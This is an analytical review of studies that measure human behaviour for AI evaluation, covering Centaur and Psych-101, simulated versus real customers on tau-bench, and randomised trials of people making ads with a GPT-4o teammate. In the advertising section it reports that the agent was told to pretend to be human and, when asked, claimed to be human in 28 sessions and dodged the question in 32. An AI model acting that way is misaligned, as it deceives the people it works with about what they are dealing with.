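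A single error rate is a poor model of a cooperative agent's human partner. An agent that relies on a person to find the right reply should be more cautious when finding it takes several steps of reasoning.

### One dataset from 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Psych-101, a dataset that covers many kinds of task, each less densely than the two-by-two games cover their one narrow kind. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, including gambling, memory and categorisation tasks. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions, what the person saw, and every choice in order.

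They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. The result, Centaur, is in effect a behaviour clone for 160 tasks. The table gives the average of −log p over people's choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to each choice, so lower is better. Rows aren't comparable with each other because the tasks differ.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological model |
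| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Adding a third option was a fairly small change, since the training data included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a new domain. Centaur also did well in six other kinds of experiment, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

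The comparison with the specialised models is somewhat uneven. Binz and colleagues gave these models one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier choices in the session. For the new tasks, they also reused the specialised models' parameters from the most similar training experiment.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

Critics suspected that these habits explained much of Centaur's success. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur could beat the specialised models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when it wasn't given a person's earlier choices.

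Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text in the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four when the researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always choose option J. When they left only the past choices, it beat them in two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

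The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict people rather than obey commands, and the instruction came before a record of someone who had plainly not followed it. The best prediction was that this person would keep not following it. Centaur's predictions also got significantly worse in every altered condition, so it had been using the missing text to some extent.

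Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about these findings, but they had not replied when its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. The tests on unfamiliar tasks in their original article are a partial answer, and Liu and Ding didn't address them. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted", but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof.

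Oh and Gobet (2026) later tested the criticism more widely in an independent study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing, and with only the past choices they did worse still. So past choices alone are not enough on average, though Liu and Ding were right that the instructions matter little.

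The drop probably exaggerates how much the models depend on those details. A model that lacked information could guess evenly and do no worse than chance. A model that scored below chance made confident mistakes, perhaps because the altered text looked unlike anything in its training. Training new models on the altered text would be a cleaner test.

A separate objection is that good predictions don't make Centaur a model of human thought. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Critics quoted in a *Science* news report (O'Grady, 2025) said it can recall far more digits than people can. An agent that practised with Centaur might learn to rely on its partner remembering more than a person could.

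The two sides disagree less about theory than the headlines suggest. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) regard Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, but they note that before publication its creators toned down their claim to have a unified model of cognition. The published Centaur article leaves turning the model into a unified theory to future research.

### More people or more tasks

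Oh and Gobet also measured how much additional participants improve a model's predictions. They trained models on a sixteenth of the people in Psych-101, then an eighth, a quarter, half and all of them, while keeping all 160 experiments. For their largest model, the four doublings lowered the average of −log p by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

Accuracy on 18 new experiments had much more room to improve. Only three of Oh and Gobet's 14 trained models predicted people's behavior in these experiments better than the best language model not trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet think adding experiments would probably help more than adding people, but this is a guess because they didn't vary the number of experiments.

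The formula for the variance helps with the budget. If preparing a task costs as much as c comparisons, the most precise estimate of the average advantage comes from

n = (σ/τ) × √c

comparisons per task. Suppose σ = 1, τ = 0.5 and a new kitchen costs as much as 100 comparisons. Then n is 20, and a budget of 1,200 pays for ten kitchens, with a standard error of 0.17. Spending the same budget on five kitchens with 140 comparisons each gives 0.23. If a program generates the tasks and c falls to 1, the best n is only 2.

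Testing many people on one task is still better for a developer whose product does only that task, or who wants to know how different kinds of people respond to it. Having the same people do several tasks also helps researchers separate differences between people from differences between tasks. Zhu and colleagues' participants each played 20 games, but researchers can't follow anyone in Psych-101 from one experiment to another. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes Psych-101's successor, which has 208,021 participants and hundreds of experiments but the same limitation.

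### Integrative experiment design

In integrative experiment design, researchers first list the ways tasks of some kind can differ, and treat each combination as a point in a space. They sample points from the whole space, run the same experiment at each, and fit a model of how the result depends on the task's features. They then test the model's predictions at points nobody has tried.

The two-by-two games come close to this, but Psych-101 doesn't, because Binz and colleagues chose experiments that had public data and could be written as text. They acknowledge a strong bias towards Western participants and list social psychology and economic games among the areas still to be added. These gaps make Psych-101 a weak basis for predicting how people work together.

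Overcooked would suit this method because a program can generate new kitchens. Researchers could sample different kitchens for each participant, varying the width of the passages, the number of pots and how much each cook can do alone. They could then see which agents do better in which kinds of kitchen, which is more useful than an average if the agents' ranking changes from kitchen to kitchen.

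The average depends on how researchers define the space of games. Zhu and colleagues' completeness figures are for a mix in which a third of games have no dominant option. The Nash equilibrium would probably score higher if more of the games had one. Researchers should therefore fix the space and the sampling weights before collecting data, and base them on the situations in which people will use the system.

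A more serious objection is that choosing between A and B for a few seconds is very different from working together. Zhu and colleagues gave players a new opponent in every game and no feedback, to prevent learning, so their data can't show how partners settle on a convention or adapt to each other's habits, which had large effects in Overcooked and Hanabi. Zhu and colleagues also point out that in real life the outcomes and the other person's intentions are often ambiguous.

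This is a limit of the sampled games. Researchers could sample longer tasks in the same way, but they would cover fewer of them. The main experiment took about 780 hours of participants' time, which is enough for 1,560 half-hour sessions with an AI partner, or 100 different tasks with about 15 people in each. That is far fewer than 2,416 tasks, but 20 times as many as the Overcooked studies used.

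## Customer-service tasks: real users compared with simulated ones

A study can include only as many long tasks as people have time for. Developers of customer-service agents usually avoid this limit by having a user simulator play the customer. In 2026, two teams compared such simulators with people on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 customer-service tasks for an invented shop and 50 for an invented airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

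In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to learn this by talking to her, then return the bottle and tell her the two amounts.

A rule then scores the conversation:

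reward = (database correct) × (information given).

Each factor is 0 or 1. The database is correct if it is identical to the one a correct solution would produce, however the conversation went. This works only if each task has a single right outcome, so Yao and colleagues kept rerunning the tasks and rewording the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. An agent can still score 1 while breaking the policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation.

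Earlier tests of such agents used recorded conversations, simulators with hand-written rules, or people hired online. Unlike a recording, a language model playing the customer can react to what a new agent says, and it can repeat a task as often as needed. Repetition matters because a company needs an agent that succeeds every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate the chance that k attempts would all succeed as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k attempts. By this estimate, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding once but only a 21% chance of succeeding four times in a row. One person couldn't provide eight independent attempts, because after the first they would know what the agent would ask.

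Newer benchmarks still use simulated customers. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), part of τ-bench's successor lets both the agent and the simulated customer use tools. *T1-Bench* (2026) also runs without people.

### People in the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people did each task, producing 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Participants then answered a survey about the agent. The researchers also ran 31 language models as customers with the same agent and tasks.

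The participants were real people playing customers, and none of them had an order to return. A language model screened the conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which the participant seemed to have played the role properly and answered the survey carefully. The model also checked for survey answers that seemed to come from an AI. In a test on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable. Screening like this may remove confused or careless customers, whom a real shop would have to serve.

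Zhou and colleagues distinguish between using a simulator to play the customer and using it to judge the agent. Their User-Sim Index is the unweighted average of six scores, each from 0 to 100.

| Score | What it compares between simulator and people |
| --- | --- |
| Communication style | Length of messages, politeness, variation |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early |
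| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions, pushback |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan |
| Outcome calibration | How often the agent succeeds |
| Evaluation | Survey answers about the same conversations |

Each of the four behavioural scores averages several measurements. If M is the simulator's figure and H the figure for people, the score for one measurement is

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H).

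GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of only 7.

To measure outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty by the agent's average success across all the simulators. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the success rates with simulated and human customers, with each level weighted by its share of the tasks. The score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The evaluation score uses the same formula, but replaces the ECE with the average gap between survey answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

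When the researchers compared groups of participants with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. A simulator with a high index can still give inaccurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced success rates as accurately as another group of people did (both had an ECE of 0.081), but its index was only 60.3 because it didn't write like a customer. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but its success rates were less accurate, with an ECE of 0.172. A developer who only wanted the right success rate would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with GPT-5.1.

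The behavioural scores also compare averages across customers, so a simulator that made every customer slightly impatient could match a population in which most people are patient and a few are furious, even though the furious ones may be the hardest for the agent.

### Easier customers and kinder judges

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When general-purpose language models played the customer, most made the tasks easier than people did. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A participant gave details in fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns, while GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences and took three. The simulators also complained less than people did when the agent made mistakes.

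Other researchers had trained four of the models to imitate users or sound human. Success rates with these four were lower than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions, which seems likely because they also scored poorly on the index.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

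Simulators also rated the experience more favorably than participants did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like, on a question with only three options. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

The automatic reward was a poor measure of what participants thought. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

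The reward may still be right when people disagree with it. A participant may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card, and will never find the mistake on a bank statement. But the reward's rule can also reject a reasonable solution that its designers didn't anticipate, and later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. A developer needs the database check to find mistakes that customers miss, and the survey to find out whether customers would come back.

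Simulated customers can miss mistakes too. *GAUGE* (2026) reports that they were satisfied despite a failed task at rates of 44% to 70%, depending on the simulator and the measure. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust their ratings, but the 70.6% among Zhou and colleagues' participants suggests that people have a similar weakness.

### Customers from four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, investigated whether a simulator represents some groups of people better than others. They first changed only the simulator. On the 115 retail tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A 9-point gap between two agents could therefore come entirely from testing them with different simulators.

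For the comparison with people, the researchers ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. They recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, although one group had only 22. Six groups were in the United States, divided by age and by whether participants spoke Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. The other three were young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks with the GPT-4o agent.

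| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
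| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the simulated success rate was 50.0%. This nearly matched the real rate for speakers of Standard American English but was about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the researchers selected White participants for the first group and Black participants for the second, and relied on participants' own reports of their dialect, so the study can't show whether the wording of their messages caused the difference.

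The evidence that the simulator is an especially poor stand-in for Indian participants is weaker. Forty people doing four tasks each provide about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of about 7 points by chance. India's error of 18.9 points is only 3.3 points above Kenya's 15.6, and the agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

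The simulator also seemed to understate the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstate it on moderate ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was three in five.

Part of this is probably regression to the mean, because a task can fail five times through bad luck. If all true success rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely before the runs, a task with c successes in n runs has an expected true rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is 14% after no successes in five and 57% after three. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the understatement on the hardest tasks, but very little of the overstatement on the moderate ones. Rerunning the simulator on the 18 chosen tasks would give a fairer comparison.

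The same problem affects a test in which the researchers told the simulator to be less polite. They attribute the move of 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty to the new prompt, but many tasks would have moved without it, because a task with a true success rate of 60% succeeds in exactly three of five attempts only 35% of the time.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators mostly make tasks easier, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions.

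| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 451 in the United States | Nine groups in four countries |
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Customer's personality | Kept in the instructions | Removed from the instructions |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% in the United States |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

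The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Averaged over all difficulties, the simulator in the smaller study also made the tasks a little easier than US participants did. The way Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty made errors in both directions likely, because the simulated success rate can't be too high for a task that never succeeds in simulation, or too low for one that always does.

Participant screening may also affect the measured gap. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the human customers had presumably misunderstood or overlooked part of their instructions. Zhou and colleagues' screening would have removed some conversations like these, so the gap they measured may be too small. Since the agents and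 tasks also differed, neither the 14-point gap in one study nor the 5-point gap in the other is a sound correction to subtract from another benchmark's results.

### What simulators are good for

Comparing ten versions of an agent on all 165 tasks, with eight attempts at each, takes 13,200 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take a person 35 to 40 minutes, so human customers would need about 2,000 hours. A simulator can run these conversations overnight, and again after the next change to the agent. It also spares people from dealing with an undertrained agent.

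A simulator that gets agents' success rates wrong may still rank them well if it makes the tasks easier by a similar amount for all of them. *GAUGE* reports that the ranking of 25 agents stayed largely the same when the simulator changed. But the rankings were much less reliable among the 11 best agents, where the rank correlation was 0.51. This matters because developers usually have to choose between good agents.

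There is direct evidence from people that simulators can be useful for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small general-purpose assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, so they detected no benefit from the training. When the simulator had first been trained on real users' messages to chatbots, the figure rose to 58.1% (± 3.8 points). Both simulators were built from the same language model, so the human data probably explains the difference.

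On an automatic benchmark, the assistant trained with the role-playing model had a 55.4% win rate over the untrained one. Without the human test, this would have looked like a modest improvement.

### Calibrating a simulator

Calibration starts with a sample of human conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The participants should resemble the agent's future users. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, a correction based only on speakers of Standard American English would have been close to zero, leaving the estimate for speakers of African American Vernacular English about 11 points too high.

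The developer should compare behaviour as well as success rates, because two errors can cancel out. A simulator might make the task easier by revealing too much and harder by forgetting its instructions, yet still match the human success rate. If the next agent is better at dealing with forgetful customers, the errors will no longer cancel. The developer also needs separate sets of human conversations for improving the simulator and testing it, just as the Overcooked experiments needed separate games for the training clone and the human proxy.

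The success rate can then be corrected. Let H be the agent's success rate with people on a random sample of tasks, S₁ its rate with the simulator on the same tasks, and S₂ its rate with the simulator on all the tasks. A standard statistical estimate is

corrected rate = H + b × (S₂ − S₁).

Suppose the agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 of these tasks, it succeeds 76% of the time with the simulator and 62% with people. The sample was slightly harder than the full set, so with b = 1 the corrected rate is 64%, 2 points higher than the rate measured with people.

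The best value of b depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and human results on the same task. With that b and many simulated tasks, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human data alone. If ρ is 0.7, adding the simulator to 100 human conversations gives an estimate as precise as one from about 196 human conversations. The equivalent number is only 106 if ρ is 0.24.

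The lower value may be closer to current practice. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations to test a new way of steering simulators. They trained a model to turn a conversation into written instructions on how the customer behaves, and added these to the simulator's prompt. Their best simulator scored 0.62 for predicting whether each human conversation had succeeded, compared with about 0.5 for guessing at the right overall rate. This is equivalent to a ρ of roughly 0.24. Averaging the results of several runs of each simulated task should raise ρ.

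The table shows how far the simulated success rate was from the rate with people, using commands based on the recorded conversations.

| Language model playing the customer | Ordinary prompt | With the added commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points |

The method helped one model, made no difference to another and made the third much worse. A rival method gave the most human-like behaviour on one measure, but that measure used the same list of features the rival method was designed to match. With Gemini, the rival method missed the human success rate by 34 points, a larger error than with no persona. A simulator can therefore sound more like a person and still give a worse estimate of how the agent will do with people.

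Calibration has to be repeated when the agent changes, because customers respond to what the agent says. Zhou and colleagues tested five simulators with a different agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators' ranking on the index stayed much the same. But the human conversations came from the GPT-5.2 agent, so this doesn't show how people would have behaved with the Gemini agent. Kantharuban and Mueller also tested only one agent on these tasks, and they call for human studies with several agents.

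In *MIMESIS*, a paper from Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, though they were tested only with other simulators. *MIMESIS* also reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeds with 63.6% of real users on τ-bench and with 82.4% to 84.4% of customers simulated by leading language models. The 63.6% is exactly what Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, which suggests that Phan and colleagues reused the older figure. If so, part of the gap of about 20 points may exist because GPT-5.5 is a better agent than GPT-5.2, and measuring how much would require new conversations with people.

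## Advertising teams: randomised trials with language-model teammates

τ-bench can score a conversation automatically because each task has one right outcome. An advertisement has no right outcome, so researchers need people to tell them whether it is any good. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, asked people twice. They had participants make ads with either another person or an AI agent, paid other people to rate the ads, and then ran a sample of them on the social media platform X.

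### Two kinds of partner

In October 2024, 2,500 people in the United States joined the study through Prolific. The researchers' own platform, Pairit, randomly assigned each person to a human partner or to an agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Participants earned $9 and a chance at a $100 prize, which depended on how many ads they submitted and how good the ads were.

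Both partners worked on a shared page. They could chat, edit the text, choose a picture or have an image generator make one. Every ten seconds, Pairit sent GPT-4o the current ad, a screenshot of the image and the history of the session, and the model chose an action or waited. The model could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Pairit stored every message and edit with a timestamp, including nearly 1.9 million changes to the text.

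People were randomly assigned to a human or AI partner, but dropout was probably uneven. Those assigned to the AI waited at most five seconds, while those assigned to a human had to wait for one to arrive, and that person might leave later. The researchers excluded 83 human pairs in which one partner didn't finish, and analysed 1,258 people with an AI partner and 976 with a human one. If the original split was even, the human-human group lost about 22% of its members and the other group almost none. The remaining groups were similar in age, gender and personality, but those who stayed in the human-human group may have been more patient.

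### More ads per person, fewer per team

Human pairs submitted 7.6 ads on average, and teams of one person and an AI submitted 5.8. Ju and Aral describe this as 50% more ads per worker, since each member of a human pair accounts for about 3.9 ads. But the average team with an AI submitted 24% fewer ads than the average human pair. Part of the gain per worker may come from the platform's rules, because both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission.

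Another 1,168 people each rated up to 40 ads on seven-point scales. They rated the text of human-AI ads 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower, and were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The image result is less certain. In the smaller sample of ads that the researchers ran on X, the image difference was 0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.05, after they allowed for several ads coming from the same team.

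The text result has a different problem, because raters judged whether the text was "present" as well as "clear, relevant, and engaging". Participants with an AI partner filled in each piece of text about 15 to 17 percentage points more often. If missing text lowers an ad's rating by two points, a gap of 15 percentage points would lower the average rating by 0.3 points, almost the whole difference. (The real gap between the ads may be smaller, because the completion figures seem to include participants who submitted nothing.) Comparing only complete ads would show whether the AI improved the writing or only made participants more likely to fill in the text.

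The texts written with the AI were also more alike, which isn't surprising, since the same model worked on all of them. The experiment had over a thousand human participants but only one language model, so it can't show how far the results apply to other models.

### What the logs can explain

People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner and made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. A larger share of their messages was about the task, and a smaller share was social or emotional, according to labels from a smaller language model. Ju and Aral interpret this as a shift from doing the work to delegating it.

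The agent's instructions could have produced some of this shift. They required it to ask for confirmation before every action and to keep the user engaged with questions and suggestions, so many of the extra messages may have been replies. Testing a version of the agent that acted without asking would show how much of the change comes from this prompt rather than from working with an AI.

The researchers also conclude that task-focused communication made human-AI teams more productive and improved their ads. But they didn't assign teams to a style of communication, and people who are good at the task may also talk about it more. Even as a correlation, the productivity result is weak. The published coefficients imply that human-AI teams that sent only task-focused messages made 0.5 more ads than those that sent none, with a standard error of about 0.9. The correlation with text ratings is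 stronger.

The researchers also instructed the agent to pretend to be human. In 97 sessions, participants asked who their partner was or named an AI system. The agent said it was an AI in 37 of these, claimed to be human in 28 and avoided the question in 32. In the survey afterwards, the researchers scored 94.5% of participants with an AI partner as having identified it correctly, but only 57.4% of those with a human partner. The scoring exaggerates this contrast because it treated the neutral middle answer as a belief that the partner was an AI, so participants who were unsure counted as correct if their partner was an AI and incorrect if their partner was human.

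### From ratings to clicks

Raters are paid to look at an ad, but users of X can scroll past it. In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the ads on X in 400 campaigns of five ads, each in different postcode areas. The ads appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks.

In the field test, the estimated click rate was 1% lower for ads from human-AI teams than for ads from the other teams, with a 95% interval from about 6% lower to 4% higher. It was unclear from the laboratory ratings whether better text would make up for worse images, but the field test suggests that the overall difference is small.

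In the field test, ads rated one point higher for text got about 3.5% more clicks. Raters' estimates of whether they would click did not help predict clicks once the model included their ratings of text and image. The true link between text quality and clicks may be stronger, because both measures are noisy. Each ad had only about four ratings and four clicks, and an ad expected to get four clicks will often get two or six by chance.

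The researchers go a step further and multiply the AI's text advantage by the link between text ratings and clicks:

0.322 × 0.035 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1% more clicks. They conclude that the AI raised the click rate through better text. This is possible, but they didn't randomise the quality of the text, and teams that wrote well may have done other things well too. The field test is also too imprecise to detect a 1% difference directly.

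X also shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond, so two ads in the same campaign can reach different audiences. Comparing the ads' results on X is appropriate for an advertiser who will use X anyway. The laboratory ratings are better evidence for a researcher who wants to know which ad the same people would prefer, because ads were assigned to raters at random.

### Randomised personalities

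*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) describes a second experiment within the first. The agent's prompt described someone high or low in each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Pairit randomised each trait separately, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible personalities. Few participants worked with any particular personality, but about half worked with an agent high in conscientiousness, so the researchers could use all 1,258 people to estimate that trait's effect. Participants also answered ten questions about their own personality.

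The largest effect was an interaction between the person's extraversion and the agent's conscientiousness. A conscientious agent's effect on ad quality was 0.39 standard deviations worse for people with the highest possible extraversion score than for people with the lowest. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 among participants, so for two people one standard deviation apart, the effect differs by only about 0.39 × 0.2 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations of ad quality.

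The prompts also changed the agent's messages only slightly. On measures designed to detect each trait, such as how often the agent asked for permission, agents high and low in the trait differed by d = 0.12 to 0.17. Such small changes could still affect the ads, but they make a large effect less plausible.

Five human traits and five agent traits give 25 combinations to test for every outcome, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. No combination had a significant effect on how participants rated the teamwork. The ad-quality analysis used individual ratings, but Pairit assigned a personality once per person, and each person's ads received about 24 ratings in total. The p-values are too small unless the standard errors account for this grouping of ratings by person.

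Ju and Aral say that the pairings were not fully predictable and the exact effects probably depend on the model. A new trial could preregister the three strongest pairings and test them with another model. Until then, the pairings are better treated as hypotheses than as advice on which personality to give an assistant.

### Which comparison answers which question

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, which Ju and Aral acknowledge as a limitation. This limitation matters because "does the AI help?" can mean several things, and each needs a different comparison.

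| Comparison | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Person with AI against person alone | Does the AI help the person? |
| Person with AI against AI alone | Does the person improve on what the AI would do? |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Is it worth combining them? |
| Person with AI against two people | Can an AI replace a colleague? |
| Two people against one person | Does a second person help? |

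The advertising experiment answers only the fourth question. Its published results are consistent with a person working alone submitting either five ads or seven. If the number is five, working with the AI added 0.8 ads, a gain of 16%. If it is seven, working with the AI reduced output by 1.2 ads, and human pairs simply wasted a lot of time coordinating.

The missing groups would have been fairly easy to add. People working alone don't have to wait for a partner. GPT-4o could have made several hundred ads without any participants, and the same raters could have judged them without knowing how the ads were made.

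*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

People with AI did better than people alone, by g = 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by g = 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so people would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. In a similar task with photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

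These examples fit the general pattern, in which people working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured averages tends to be too high by chance. If people and AI are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations, as with about 30 people, the higher one will be about 0.1 standard deviations too high on average. The bias is smaller when one of them is clearly better.

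The systems and tasks in the meta-analysis are also older. About 85% of the results came from decisions between fixed options, where the combination did worse by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, it did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Language models have made creative tasks much more common since then. If the pattern for relative skill still holds, though, better AI would make it harder for a person to add anything.

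Newer trials mostly measure the effect of giving people AI. Ju and Aral cite trials in which chatbots cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40% and raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14% on average. Neither figure shows whether the AI would have done as well without the person.

### Trials of systems that keep changing

Researchers call trials of AI's effect on human performance "human uplift studies", though some have found no improvement. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running one in mid-2025. The studies covered subjects such as biological risk, cybersecurity and medicine, and had a median of 110 participants. The table compares the difficulties the experts described with what happened in the advertising experiment.

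| Stage | Difficulty | Proposed remedies | Advertising experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | A few tasks stand in for many | Shared libraries of tasks | One task |
| Design | No obvious control group | Agreed conventions, stated openly | Human pairs with an image generator |
| Recruitment | The right people are rare or expensive | Studying staged product launches | Prolific workers, not marketers |
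| Recruitment | Uneven skill with AI | Testing, training, balanced groups | Asked about experience after the task |
| Execution | The model changes | Fixed versions | One dated version, four days |
| Execution | The control group uses AI | Monitoring, restricted laptops, amnesties | Outside AI use possible in both groups |
| Execution | Expectations affect performance | Assessors who don't know the condition | Raters saw only the finished ads |
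| Documentation | Secrecy about methods | Fuller reports for selected readers | Prompts published |
| Documentation | Results go out of date | Fixed versions, shared tasks | GPT-4o from August 2024 |

A control group without AI is increasingly hard to maintain. Suppose AI raises scores by 10 points and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The measured difference falls to 7 points, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it, since (1/0.7)² ≈ 2. The experts proposed monitoring the control group and removing people who use AI, or offering an amnesty afterwards so that people admit using it and researchers can exclude their data.

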